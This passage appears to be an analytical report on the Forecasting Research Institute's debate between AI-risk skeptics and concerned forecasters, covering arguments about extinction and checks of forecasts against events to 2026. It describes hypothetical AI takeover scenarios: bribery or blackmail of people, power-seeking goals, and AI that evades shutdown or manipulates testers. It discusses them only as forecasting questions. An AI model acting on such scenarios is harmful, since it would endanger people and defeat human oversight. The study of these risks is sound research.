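The groups' agreement about the period after 2100 may be more substantial. The survey did not ask which outcomes the skeptics had in mind for later centuries, but at least some of them thought extinction would become more likely. Blake, a skeptic, wrote that superforecasters on another platform gave far higher estimates for extinction by 2200 than the skeptics gave here for 2100. Blake's own estimate for 2200 was 4%.

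The concerned group was also more optimistic about the best case. It gave a 38% chance to a world with powerful AI and very high well-being, almost three times the skeptics' figure. The skeptics expected more middling futures, including one in which powerful AI was too expensive to use widely or people chose not to use it.

### How long the step to superhuman AI would take

The skeptics' median forecasts implied a gap of at least 350 years between powerful AI and AI that dominates the world. FRI studied their written reasons and held three follow-up calls to find out why. Some skeptics thought that AI able to do 95% of cognitive work would still leave many important tasks to people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also expected AI's physical skills to lag behind its intellectual ones, and thought it would need physical skills to gain control of resources. Others doubted that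 AI could learn enough from text, and two said they would change their views if it could learn from sensory data as people do.

Quentin, in the concerned group, replied that AI would not need robots, because it could act through computer systems or through people it had bribed or blackmailed. But Quentin thought the skeptics' most interesting point was how long businesses might take to adopt AI.

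The concerned group's main argument was that human-level AI would speed up AI research. Kim, a skeptic, answered that technologies often help to improve themselves without causing explosive progress. Trucks carry truck parts, and engineers use computer chips to design better chips. The outcome depends on how strong the feedback is. If a 10% improvement leads to another 5%, and that to another 2.5%, the total gain levels off at around 20%. If each improvement leads to a larger one, progress accelerates until some necessary resource runs out.

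Kim also argued that AI companies were not short of clever people. They could already have hired many more researchers but judged it not worth the cost, so AI researchers that cost as much as human ones might change little. Xander, in the concerned group, replied that talented researchers are hard to find and slow to train, while copies of an AI would be cheap and available immediately. Xander added that historically, more people meant more inventions, which produced the resources to support more people. This loop weakened in the 1960s, when population growth stopped keeping up with the economy, but data centres full of AI researchers could restart it without waiting 20 years for each new generation.

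Dean, another skeptic, objected that data centres take years to build and that chip factories could not quickly produce even five times as many chips. Even if an AI invented better chip-making machines, someone would still have to build them.

Kim accepted that AI researchers who were much cheaper than people would be "a different story", so that part of the dispute depends on a measurable cost. Dean's objection holds no matter how cheap the researchers are, but it only suggests that the transition would take years instead of months. The skeptics need other reasons to expect it to take centuries.

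A survey after the 2022 tournament gives some idea of how much the forecasts depended on when advanced AI would arrive. Hadshar reports that participants were asked to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the world just as profoundly. With this assumption, the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without it. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The new question covered extinction from any cause, so the comparison may overstate the assumption's effect. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', so most of their disagreement must have been about what would happen after such AI arrived.

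### Whether AI would have goals that lead to killing everyone

Both groups thought AI could develop such goals. The concerned group considered this very likely for a sufficiently advanced system, while the skeptics saw no strong reason to expect these goals over others. Gus, a skeptic, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected some other skeptics would find this high.

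Many skeptics thought AI would probably be indifferent to people. Blake pointed out that nobody has tried to kill every cockroach. The concerned group replied that indifference could be enough to cause extinction, since humans have wiped out species they had nothing against. Vincent imagined an AI that only wanted to add money to a bank account and might look after people until they stopped being useful.

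Eve, a skeptic, raised a more technical objection by quoting Andrei Plakhov, who led AI work at the Russian company Yandex. In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible kills everyone to get more resources. Plakhov argued that engineers limit an AI's goals through regularization, which rewards simple and modest solutions, so the real goal would be more like making plenty of paper clips within a fixed time and budget. Such an AI might steal, evade taxes or ignore safety rules, but it would gain nothing from taking over the world.

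Wesley, in the concerned group, replied that few worried researchers still relied on the paper-clip story. They were more concerned that an AI might understand what people wanted without caring about it. Wesley also cited a mathematical result by the AI researcher Alex Turner that many kinds of agents, including some with limited goals, have incentives to seek power. Eve answered that the behavior described as power-seeking in the theory would in practice be shortcuts that made an AI worse at its job. The two ended by looking for a narrower question to debate. Wesley had already raised a good one, whether stealing and evading taxes differ in kind from taking over the world, or only in how powerful the AI is.

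Some skeptics also expected AI to pick up human values from human data. Stella, in the concerned group, argued that an AI could learn to imitate people without sharing their motives, just as a person can learn to predict an animal's behaviour without thinking like the animal. The AI could then behave very differently from people in a new situation.

Both sides sometimes argued from the share of possible AI goals that killing everyone would serve. Skeptics said this share was small, and concerned participants said it was most of them. These estimates are weak evidence because developers don't pick an AI's goals at random. The risk depends on which goals training tends to produce, and in 2023 neither side had much evidence about that. Turner's result shows that many goals would give an AI a reason to seek power, but it doesn't show how likely a trained system is to have one of those goals and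 act on it.

### Whether killing everyone is feasible

Skeptics thought that even a hostile AI would struggle to kill everyone. Ike noted that about three-quarters of the people of Papua New Guinea, more than 7 million, live off the land in rural areas. One team in the 2022 tournament pointed to 2 million people in the Sahara and about 10,000 in uncontacted tribes. The tribes alone have twice as many people as the tournament's threshold for extinction.

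They also saw a tension in the case for concern. Kim argued that a weak AI would have more reason to see people as a threat but might fail to kill them, while an AI strong enough to succeed would have less need to. Xander answered that a very powerful AI would still want the Earth's resources, especially before it had access to those of other planets.

The concerned group expected a superintelligent AI to find methods that nobody had thought of. This is hard to argue against, but also hard to turn into a probability. Some of the more specific suggestions address the problem of remote survivors, since living in an isolated village is good protection against a virus but not against a change in the atmosphere. In 2022, one team imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined one that cooled the planet to suit its computers.

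Pascal made unusual progress on this point by asking the skeptics whether they would be more worried if AI could kill everyone with less than 0.1% of its resources. Flint said yes, and Claire, another skeptic, saw some merit in the idea. Claire reasoned that people mostly leave ants alone but might not if getting rid of them took almost no effort. Pascal then suggested that the answer depended on growth. If AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for 30 years, it would be about 66 times its original size, and Pascal thought killing everyone would probably still take more than 0.1% of AI's resources. At 30% a year, the economy would be about 2,600 times its original size, and Pascal thought it would probably take less. These thresholds are guesses, but they replace a vague disagreement about AI's power with one about a quantity people can estimate.

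### How well society would respond

James, a skeptic, compared society to an immune system that would react if AI did something harmful, so one bad event would not be enough to raise James's estimate. Other skeptics expected developers to test AI thoroughly and governments to regulate it as soon as they saw a threat. James also described a "warning paradox", in which greater worry among safety researchers would lead them to do more to prevent a disaster. Their high estimates were therefore part of the reason James's was low.

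Riley, in the concerned group, replied that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that governments had handled climate change badly. Riley also thought that a company that saw a small chance of causing a catastrophe and a much larger chance of becoming rich would probably go ahead, because it would keep the profits while everyone shared the danger.

Both sides cited the history of nuclear weapons as support. Blake counted nuclear war among the predicted disasters that had not happened, but admitted that it was too early to judge. Riley cited the Cuban missile crisis and other near misses as evidence that people had controlled the danger poorly. Both descriptions are accurate, and a single history isn't enough to tell how much of the absence of nuclear war was luck.

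James's immune system comparison also depends on how fast AI develops, because an immune system needs time to react to an infection. If small disasters came years before large ones, people could learn from them, but a rapid jump in AI's abilities might leave no time. Expectations about speed also affect some of the other disputes, so the disagreements overlap and can't simply be added up.

### Two ways of multiplying the steps

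Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that the two sides' arguments mirrored each other and led them to calculate the risk differently. Skeptics multiplied the probabilities of everything that had to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, and so got a low risk of extinction. Many concerned participants instead started with what had to go right for humanity to survive, and multiplying those probabilities gave them a low chance of survival. Teshi called the first method "default-success" and the second "default-failure".

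An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose superhuman AI is coming, and there are four safeguards, each with a 70% chance of working:

- researchers learn how to align AI
- the leading developers use what the researchers have learned
- governments stop careless developers
- defences contain any dangerous system that gets through

If each of the four safeguards independently has a 30% chance of failing, the risk of extinction depends on how many of them humanity needs. If any one is enough, humanity dies out only if all four fail, and the risk is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If humanity needs all four, its chance of survival is 0.7⁴, or 24%, and the risk is 76%.

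Both calculations also assume that the safeguards fail independently, which is unlikely. Rapid progress in AI, for example, could overwhelm researchers and governments at the same time. Suppose progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing if progress is slow and a 50% chance if it is fast. Each safeguard still works 70% of the time overall, but the calculated risks change.

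| Safeguards that must work for humanity to survive | Risk if they are independent | Risk if they depend on the speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| At least two | 8.4% | 15.8% |
| At least three | 34.8% | 37.0% |
| All four | 76.0% | 64.1% |

When safeguards tend to succeed or fail together, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent makes the skeptical answer too low and the concerned answer too high. If all four always succeed or fail together, both methods give 30%. To avoid this mistake, forecasters have to estimate how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened.

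It is still unclear how many safeguards humanity needs, and no formula can determine that. A method for aligning AI is useless if a careless developer ignores it, which suggests that every safeguard has to work. But a government that could reliably shut down dangerous systems might save everyone even if alignment failed, which suggests that one is enough. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and the table shows that the risk then depends heavily on how many have to work.

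Estimating the risk of disaster step by step can produce a fairly high number as well as a tiny one. Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate was in FRI's background notes in 2022, multiplied the chances that advanced, goal-directed AI would be feasible by 2070 (65%), that people would have strong incentives to build it (80%), that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (40%), and that some systems would then do great damage by seeking power (65%). The product is about 14%. One skeptic in the collaboration worked through Carlsmith's questions and got about a hundredth of their own direct forecast. They said they had been giving higher numbers partly because the future was so uncertain, and then lowered their forecast from 0.2% to 0.1%.

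A commenter on Hadshar's summary suspected that people cannot properly picture each step in a long chain, and give probabilities close to 50% when unsure. The overall probability would then depend mostly on the number of steps. Four steps at 50% each multiply to about 6%, and eight to about 0.4%. The same would happen with a list of steps needed for survival, so anyone can push the answer in the direction they favour by splitting the story into more steps.

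### Theory, base rates and extraordinary claims

On one of their video calls, Blake and Wesley came close to the root of the disagreement. Wesley compared AI progress to a car that keeps accelerating while the driver struggles to steer. Nobody can say exactly how the car will crash, Wesley argued, but it would be a mistake to infer from the driver's record so far that it won't. Blake replied that a crash would not be surprising, but that forecasting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile 1 and mile 1.1. Blake suspected that people focused on this century because it was their own.

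Blake also thought that the world was too complex for a theory to predict and that events would probably turn out in some way nobody had considered. Wesley asked why complexity should make people safer, since most random arrangements of atoms contain no living humans. The moderator wondered if the real question was whether to expect things to go well or badly by default.

Neither default is convincing as it stands. The future won't be a random arrangement of atoms, because it starts with 8 billion people who are trying to stay alive. But Blake didn't think existing safeguards were sufficient and wasn't sure people would invent better ones in time. Wesley pointed out that this uncertainty is hard to reconcile with a risk of only about one in a thousand. Blake would need to be very confident that dangerous AI would arrive too late to cause extinction by 2100 or that people would survive it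 anyway.

Skeptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments. Blake mentioned past fears that turned out to be exaggerated, such as the panic over Halley's comet, predictions of mass starvation from overpopulation, and the Y2K computer bug. The concerned group replied that base rates are a poor guide to something so new. But it also used historical comparisons, especially the many species that died out after humans arrived, so the disagreement was partly about which history to use.

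Both comparisons have weaknesses. A record of past predictions that the world would end can contain only false alarms, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. And people design and test AI systems and decide whether to release them, while the extinct animals had no such control over humans.

According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it extraordinary that AI would soon end a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary that people would go on living safely alongside something much more intelligent than themselves. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes are small in any one century, but it is very weak evidence about a new danger.

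Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary argued about who had the burden of proof. One suggested that the concerned group had to rely on theory because skeptics could say that nothing like this had ever happened, while the concerned group had to explain why the future would be different. A superforecaster thought this was probably true but no excuse, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The same person was more impressed by the simple argument that creating agents more powerful than ourselves could end with them in charge. Wesley had likewise said that the basic case for concern was simple: people were trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, and they did not know how to control what it would want.

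That short version avoids the objection to long arguments, but it mainly shows that there is a danger. To reach an estimate of 20% or 0.12%, people still have to judge how AI will develop, what goals it will have and how society will respond, so both groups need theory.

The same superforecaster also asked whether the concerned group trusted theoretical arguments in general or only about AI. If they trusted such arguments only about AI, they might be making an exception for a conclusion they already believed. FRI would like to study whether the difference between the groups appears in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments are better or worse forecasters.

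### What the skeptics thought of a 1% risk

Many skeptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. Gus wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and Blake objected to the groups' names because Blake was also concerned about AI. Blake thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity, since both were "too damn high".

That is reasonable for policies that cost little compared with the lives at stake, such as safety research or testing. It's less convincing for a policy like a decades-long ban on advanced AI, which would also delay any benefits and might be worth it if the risk is 25% but not if it's 1%. Two of the skeptics also finished with forecasts far below 1%, at one in a million.

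The groups in the 2022 tournament agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. FRI asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, between different existential risks. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, before and after the tournament. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when FRI asked them at the end to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. They may have thought AI risk was more neglected than nuclear risk, even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely. The questions did not cover how much society should spend on existential risks overall, and a large difference in probability would matter more for that decision.

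## Forecasts checked against events up to 2026

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. The total of 172 apparently counts each date and version of a question separately. The 38 settled questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

### What the tournament's participants got wrong

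Their clearest mistake was to underestimate AI. Three questions were about the best scores that language models would reach on standard tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY of reading comprehension questions about long texts. Participants also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The table shows how likely each group had considered the results that AI went on to achieve, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

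| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The median expert expected AI to win the Olympiad medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI did so less than three years after the tournament ended.

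Together, the four results probably favour the experts' view of AI by closer to 3 to 1 than 65 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes that the results are independent. The same improvements in language models raised all four, so someone who misjudged those improvements would get every question wrong. Treating the results as a single piece of evidence gives only about 3 to 1.

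The Olympiad question is also biased, because when a question asks when something will happen, forecasts that are too late tend to be proved wrong before forecasts that are too early. FRI could score it in 2025 only because AI succeeded so early. If AI had failed, the question would still be open, and nobody could yet say that the experts' forecast of 2030 was too early.

Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

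The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both subjects, and their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field. If so, the AI experts' better results would be partly luck, because their field happened to move quickly. Four results on AI and two on climate are too few to show whether the AI experts had real insight or just shared this tendency.

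Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the 3rd percentile.

Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple methods, predicting that nothing would change and predicting that current trends would continue. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but it did not beat the method of extending current trends.

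Cautious forecasts score well on most questions in a set like this. The two groups could therefore have equal overall scores even if experts had a real advantage on AI, where caution was a mistake, and superforecasters had one on subjects where it wasn't.

### Whether the more accurate forecasters saw more danger

FRI had hoped to use accuracy on near-term questions to judge whose estimates for 2100 to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' risk estimates. All the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

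Participants who forecast real events accurately did not give lower probabilities of catastrophe, which weakens one argument for the superforecasters' low estimates. In 2022, the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. If that skill reflected good judgment in general, one would expect accurate forecasters of real events to have given lower probabilities too.

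Accuracy and views on risk could still be related. Participants answered different selections of the questions, many of which were easy, so one person's score is a rough measure of their skill, and this makes correlations with skill look weaker than they are. If only a third of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.3 × √(1/3), or about 0.17, which could well go undetected with 169 participants. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions on subjects like hydrogen prices, so they could hide a link between understanding AI and worrying about it.

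More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including those on whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would be stronger evidence than a no, because it would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

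### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

The 2022 participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released. Later forecasters knew much more about language models, but most still predicted slower progress than occurred, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions, including some of his own from August 2025 for a forecasting panel run by FRI.

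| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
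| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Todd's forecasts for the two test scores were too low, and most of the panel missed by more because they expected even lower scores. Task length in the third row, which the evaluation group METR measures, is the time a skilled person would need to complete the task. In October, Todd's forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026 still seemed on course.

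Todd concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress, was one of the most accurate forecasts, as events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described.

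This ranking shows who was right about a period of rapid progress, but not who had good reasons. The boldest forecasts look best after such a period. Company leaders have a financial interest in optimism and might have said much the same if progress had stalled.

Todd's explanations for the errors are more useful. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and early the next year it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd had also misjudged how test scores rise. On the kind of curve that progress was following, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Someone who expects the next step to add only two more points will forecast far too low a score. Todd had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards,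 so the bias can be corrected.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone, including people who build AI. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven problems for which a mathematics institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, though Todd noted a month later that formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Alexander points out that even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave it only a 5% chance of happening that year.

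Events with a 5% chance do happen, so a single one proves little. Alexander's argument is that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, which is why Alexander calls the field a "forecasting anomaly", although some experts disagree that there is anything to explain. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had also underestimated progress on AI tests, even though they were competing for money.

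There are exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath the forecast was 40% and the result 40.7%. The forecast for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, was also about right, and the one for a test of software engineering was fairly close. On simple computer tasks the forecast was 60%; Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

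These forecasts looked only a year ahead, and the FrontierMath record had recently jumped from 2% to 24%, so the respondents had a strong hint that progress was accelerating. People can forecast well over a year and still make large errors over three years or more. But these results do show that careful people can sometimes make roughly accurate forecasts about AI.

### The 2023 cruxes, with four years to go

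The cruxes from the adversarial collaboration provide a different check because they cover policy and dangerous behaviour as well as AI ability. Almost all of them run to 2030, and none has an official resolution yet. The table compares eight of them with events up to December 2026, using the median forecasts and full wording that Rosenberg and colleagues published. "Risk" again means the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

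| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned / skeptics | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% | Apparently met |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% | Disputed |
| AI reliably writes long programs without bugs | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% | Disputed |
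| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% / 5% | 10% / 25.8% | 0.05% / 0.11% | Not met |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% | Not met |
| The US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% | Depends on which systems count |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% | Not established |
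| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | 0.20% / 0.12% | Depends on the reading |

**Mathematics.** The list consists of the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems that David Hilbert set in 1900, and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. AI counts as responsible if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judges that people found the key pieces of a solution by prompting it. If the Navier–Stokes solution passes formal validation, it will meet these criteria, and AI will have found it more than three years before the deadline.

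The skeptics had given this event twice the probability that the concerned group did, so being skeptical about catastrophe did not always mean expecting less of AI. In 2023, both groups expected the event to barely change their estimates of the risk. The median skeptic expected to be at 0.12% if it happened, rather than 0.10%, and the median concerned participant expected to be slightly less worried. These were ten-minute forecasts, so the small differences mean little, but neither group thought the disagreement was about mathematical ability.

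**Forecasting.** The question is whether an AI system in 2030 will beat the median forecast of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. Half of these are to be on topics with a long record of past data, such as the oil price, and half on topics without one, such as a close mayoral election in a small town. Nobody can settle the question before the contest, but researchers have already run similar contests.

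FRI runs ForecastBench, a continuous comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often need judgment about one-off events. The data were too noisy to rule out equal accuracy, but that doesn't prove the accuracy was equal. FRI also warns that the superforecasters' forecasts date from 2024 and that it has to extrapolate from them statistically.

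Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison because the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. It also objects that some of the supposed judgment questions can be answered from sports or climate records, and that one earlier model nearly copied the market prices it was shown, with a correlation of 0.994. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

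*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest to which the objection about old forecasts doesn't apply. Metaculus had ten professional forecasters compete with a team of the ten best AI systems on current questions. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. But the crux is about a single AI system, and when Metaculus ranked the competitors individually, four of the ten professionals came ahead of every AI system.

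Some of the people who know AI forecasting best have changed their minds about it. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks they are close, partly because AI can do a week's research in half an hour and so can base more of a forecast on past data. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who claimed that an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market. This is weaker evidence than a contest, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. The question now looks much more likely to resolve yes in 2030 than either group thought in 2023, but its strict wording has not yet been satisfied.

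**Programming.** The crux requires AI to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines". The difficulty is more in "reliably" and "bug-free" than in the length. Almost all programs that long contain bugs, even those by experts, so on a literal reading AI would have to do better than people. Someone who takes "bug-free" to mean that the program passes its tests could reasonably count the crux as met. The measures Todd scored don't settle this, because competitive programming problems are short and METR's measure allows AI to fail one time in five.

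**Investment and growth.** A collapse in investment would have reassured both groups, but it has not happened, and revenue figures suggest expansion. There has been no economic boom either; Todd finds no large effect on GDP so far, as most forecasters predicted. The growth crux is already hard to meet because its 4% threshold is an average. If growth were 2.5% a year from 2024 to 2026, for example, it would have to average about 5.1% from 2027 to 2030. Neither question can be settled before 2030, and investment could still collapse.

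**Testing rules.** The wording leaves open which AI systems the rule must cover. The US already required evidence of testing for some AI products in 2023, such as software that reads medical scans, so on a very literal reading the answer could have been yes from the start. The participants presumably had general-purpose AI in mind. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, which is weaker than requiring the tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The outcome will be some evidence of who understands American politics but little evidence about the risk, because the median member of each group expected the answer not to change their view of the risk.

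**Dangerous abilities.** METR or a similar organisation would have to conclude that leading models have all three abilities in the table, based on real-world evidence or tests that closely resemble real-world conditions. Each organisation applies its own standard of what counts as effective, and a panel settles disagreements between them. These conditions leave plenty of room for dispute after a partial or artificial demonstration. The concerned group's median forecast was 40% when participants had ten minutes and 25% when they had an hour, while the skeptics' was 1% both times.

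The crux about disabling an AI system is much easier to satisfy. The system must have cost at least $10 million and shown one of seven kinds of behaviour, such as trying to manipulate people or acquiring a lot of computing power on its own. The developers must disable it after the behaviour, but the wording doesn't require the behaviour to be the reason. A model that once tried to manipulate a tester might technically count if its developer later retired it to save money.

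Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with noticing how such loose wording can distort the results. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may assume that a yes would mean an alarming event, while someone who doesn't may assume it would mean a technicality. Their answers then make it look as if they would react differently to the same evidence, though they pictured different events. If the crux resolves yes on a technicality, the concerned participants would be right not to change their forecasts in the way they predicted in 2023.

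It is too early to rank the groups on these eight questions. A question can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at its deadline, so an early count favours whichever group gave the higher probability. The mathematics result favours the skeptics by 2 to 1, because they gave it twice the probability that the concerned group did. If AI passes the forecasting test, that will favour the concerned group by about 1.7 to 1 and almost cancel the skeptics' lead. The question about dangerous abilities could matter much more, because a yes would favour the concerned group by 25 to 1, whereas a no would favour the skeptics by only about 1.3 to 1.

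### From underestimating AI to underestimating catastrophe

Rosenberg and colleagues ask how much people should trust a group's estimate for 2100 if that group turns out to be right about AI in 2030, but they leave the question open. So far, superforecasters have underestimated AI progress more than experts have, which one could take as a reason to trust them less about catastrophe.

The best argument for trusting the skeptics' low estimates less is that those estimates depended partly on timing. Many skeptics in the collaboration thought AI would become very dangerous eventually, but only after 2100. People who thought an AI was 13 years from winning an Olympiad medal, when it was less than three, can also misjudge when AI will become dangerous. Their errors were mostly in the same direction, with AI advancing sooner than they forecast. Random errors would have been too early about as often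 as too late, so this pattern suggests a fault in the forecasting method.

Forecasters probably erred by relying on base rates, since AI has few similar cases and the history of earlier technologies suggests slow change. Forecasters with a good general record may still be wrong about AI. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts matched events well overall but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

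Ability is only one of the steps that lead to catastrophe. AI would also need harmful goals and the means to kill nearly everyone, and society would have to fail to stop it. MMLU scores don't measure any of these. In 2023 both groups already thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, and questions about AI's abilities in mathematics and programming had no value as cruxes for the median skeptic. A skeptic who now says that recent progress changes little is therefore being consistent. AI has also had no large effect on the economy so far, which fits the skeptics' view that impressive AI would take a long time to change the world, though three and a half years is a short test of a claim about decades.

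Distrusting everyone who underestimated AI would also leave few people to trust. The tournament's experts gave the Olympiad result only an 8.6% chance, and the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 seem to have been wrong about mathematics by almost 30 years. Those who predicted the speed of progress correctly were mostly company leaders and people who wrote bold scenarios, and they disagree with each other about the danger.

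Someone who initially trusted the tournament's two groups equally would average their forecasts of extinction from AI, 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, to get 1.7%. If the AI results favour the experts by 3 to 1, and being right about AI's abilities carries over fully to being right about extinction, the weighted average rises to 2.3%. At 65 to 1 it rises to just under 3%, because it cannot exceed the experts' own figure. The increase is smaller if skill carries over only in part, which is more plausible.

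The superforecasters seem to have been wrong about the speed of AI progress, and it is better to correct their forecast for that particular mistake. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, assuming transformative AI by 2070. Someone who still trusts them about everything except the pace of AI should use a number closer to 1% than to their original forecast. Given the same assumption, the experts said 6%. Results on mathematics or reading tests can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

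## Later panels and other studies of the same disagreement

### Superforecasters on each step of Carlsmith's argument

If people disagree about what happens after advanced AI arrives, it helps to ask them about each later step separately. Good Judgment did this by asking superforecasters, some of whom were also AI experts, to review Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and estimate how likely each of its six premises was if the earlier ones were true. They worked alone at first, then questioned each other on a shared platform, and gave their last forecasts in May 2023. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for the project. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) compares their medians with the report's original estimates.

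| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced, goal-directed AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
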